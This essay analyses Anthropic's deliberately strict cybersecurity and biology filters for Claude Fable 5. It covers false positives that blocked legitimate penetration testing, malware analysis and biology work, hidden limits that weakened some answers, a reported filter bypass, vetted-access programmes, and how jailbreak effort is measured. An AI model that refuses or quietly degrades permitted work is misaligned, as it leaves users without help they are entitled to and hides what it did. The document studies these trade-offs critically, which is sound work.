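Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity and biology that it had deliberately made too strict. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Unlike the margin of an SVM, which ideally contains no data, this margin contains real requests from legitimate users.

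Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which usually harms the user less than a refusal. If a false alarm does less harm $F$, and missed misuse still does harm $M$, then the probability of misuse above which blocking is worthwhile, $F/(F+M)$, is lower. If one case of misuse is a million times as bad as an unnecessary switch to the older model, the filter should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to misuse.

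Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions trigger the filters on average. This figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false positive rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US treated it as one, and reported that standard terms from defensive security work set off the filters far more often in testing. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who found that Fable would not read a blog post on the subject. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, set off the filter by asking for secure code. These reports give examples of harmless requests that fall inside the margin, but they don't measure how common such requests are.

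Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way past its cybersecurity filter. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. The gain in security was probably small, since less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

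In biology, Anthropic blocked almost everything at first. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the older model on biology requests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but published no detection rates. If detection did not fall, most of the earlier false positives had added no security, like the excessive margins that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found in image classifiers.

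Benchmarks can also measure how much filters hinder legitimate work, because Anthropic sells the same model as Fable, for the public, and as Mythos, with looser filters for vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 solved 55.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9%. With the stricter filters, the model therefore failed about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise solve. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports much closer scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. That gap is well within the standard error of about four points that Anthropic gave for earlier models on this test.

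### Who decides what is harmless

An image of a cup is a cup whatever the developer prefers, but the developer helps to decide which requests count as harmful. In a more detailed account of Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
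| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, applying patches, analysing logs | Allow |

This policy blocks legitimate work by penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into the companies' own systems. A tester would count such a block as a false positive, but it is correct under the policy.

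Policy changes also affect the measured error rate. Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity filter in its coding tool intervenes about 60% less often per session with Fable 5.1, partly because the company now allows users to search for software vulnerabilities. The published figure does not separate the effect of this policy change from that of better classification.

Filters can also interrupt work that their developer classes as benign. Anthropic lists taking malware apart to see how it works as a benign use, but according to a later Anthropic help page, the filters may interrupt malware analysis.

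Refusal rates also miss interference that users cannot see, because a request that gets a weakened answer still counts as answered. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with hidden limits designed to weaken its answers to some requests about AI development. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic.

### Vetted access

Melis and colleagues concluded that a classifier can separate samples with indistinguishable features only by using different features. A filter that uses only the text of a request cannot distinguish an authorised penetration tester from a criminal who types the same words, but information about the user may help.

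Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the filters for security professionals who pass a check. Anthropic describes three levels of access. The lowest covers defensive work such as malware analysis, the middle level adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and the highest covers tests of critical infrastructure. A parallel programme, developed with the US government, serves life scientists. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*.

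Vetting lets users apply once instead of facing repeated refusals, but it takes time to reach everyone who needs it. In August 2026, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in the life sciences programme, and its Fable models were still blocking professional work in biology and drug development for everyone else. Vetted users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic by default keeps their data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring.

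Knowing who a user is does not always reveal whether they intend harm either. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its published case studies were working scientists, and the company could not be certain whether the users it identified intended harm.

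### Text without a perturbation budget

The geometry described in earlier sections also applies to these filters. The probe's boundary is a flat surface through the space of the model's internal values, and T3 encloses a region of feature space. But text has no agreed measure of distance for limiting an attacker's changes. Researchers can reasonably assume that changing every pixel of a photograph by up to 8/255 leaves its subject the same. In a sentence, adding "not" can reverse the meaning, while translation can change every word and preserve it.

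The distance between embeddings matches harm poorly. In the answer pairs that T3 failed on, people had preferred one answer and rejected the other, yet the cosine similarity was above 0.95, which puts the two vectors less than 0.32 apart on a scale that runs to 2. Attackers can also rewrite a whole request and move its embedding as far as they like.

Attacks on language-model filters have no perturbation budget, so researchers cannot plot a security evaluation curve, and Tramèr's theorem about detection at twice the distance does not apply. Researchers instead measure the attacker's effort in hours or queries, and the result depends heavily on who is attacking. Paid testers found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system without a probe to answer all eight questions in full detail. Experts outside that programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

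Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak's score can change even if the model's behaviour does not. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software vulnerability in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero for added capability because every scanner detects that flaw.
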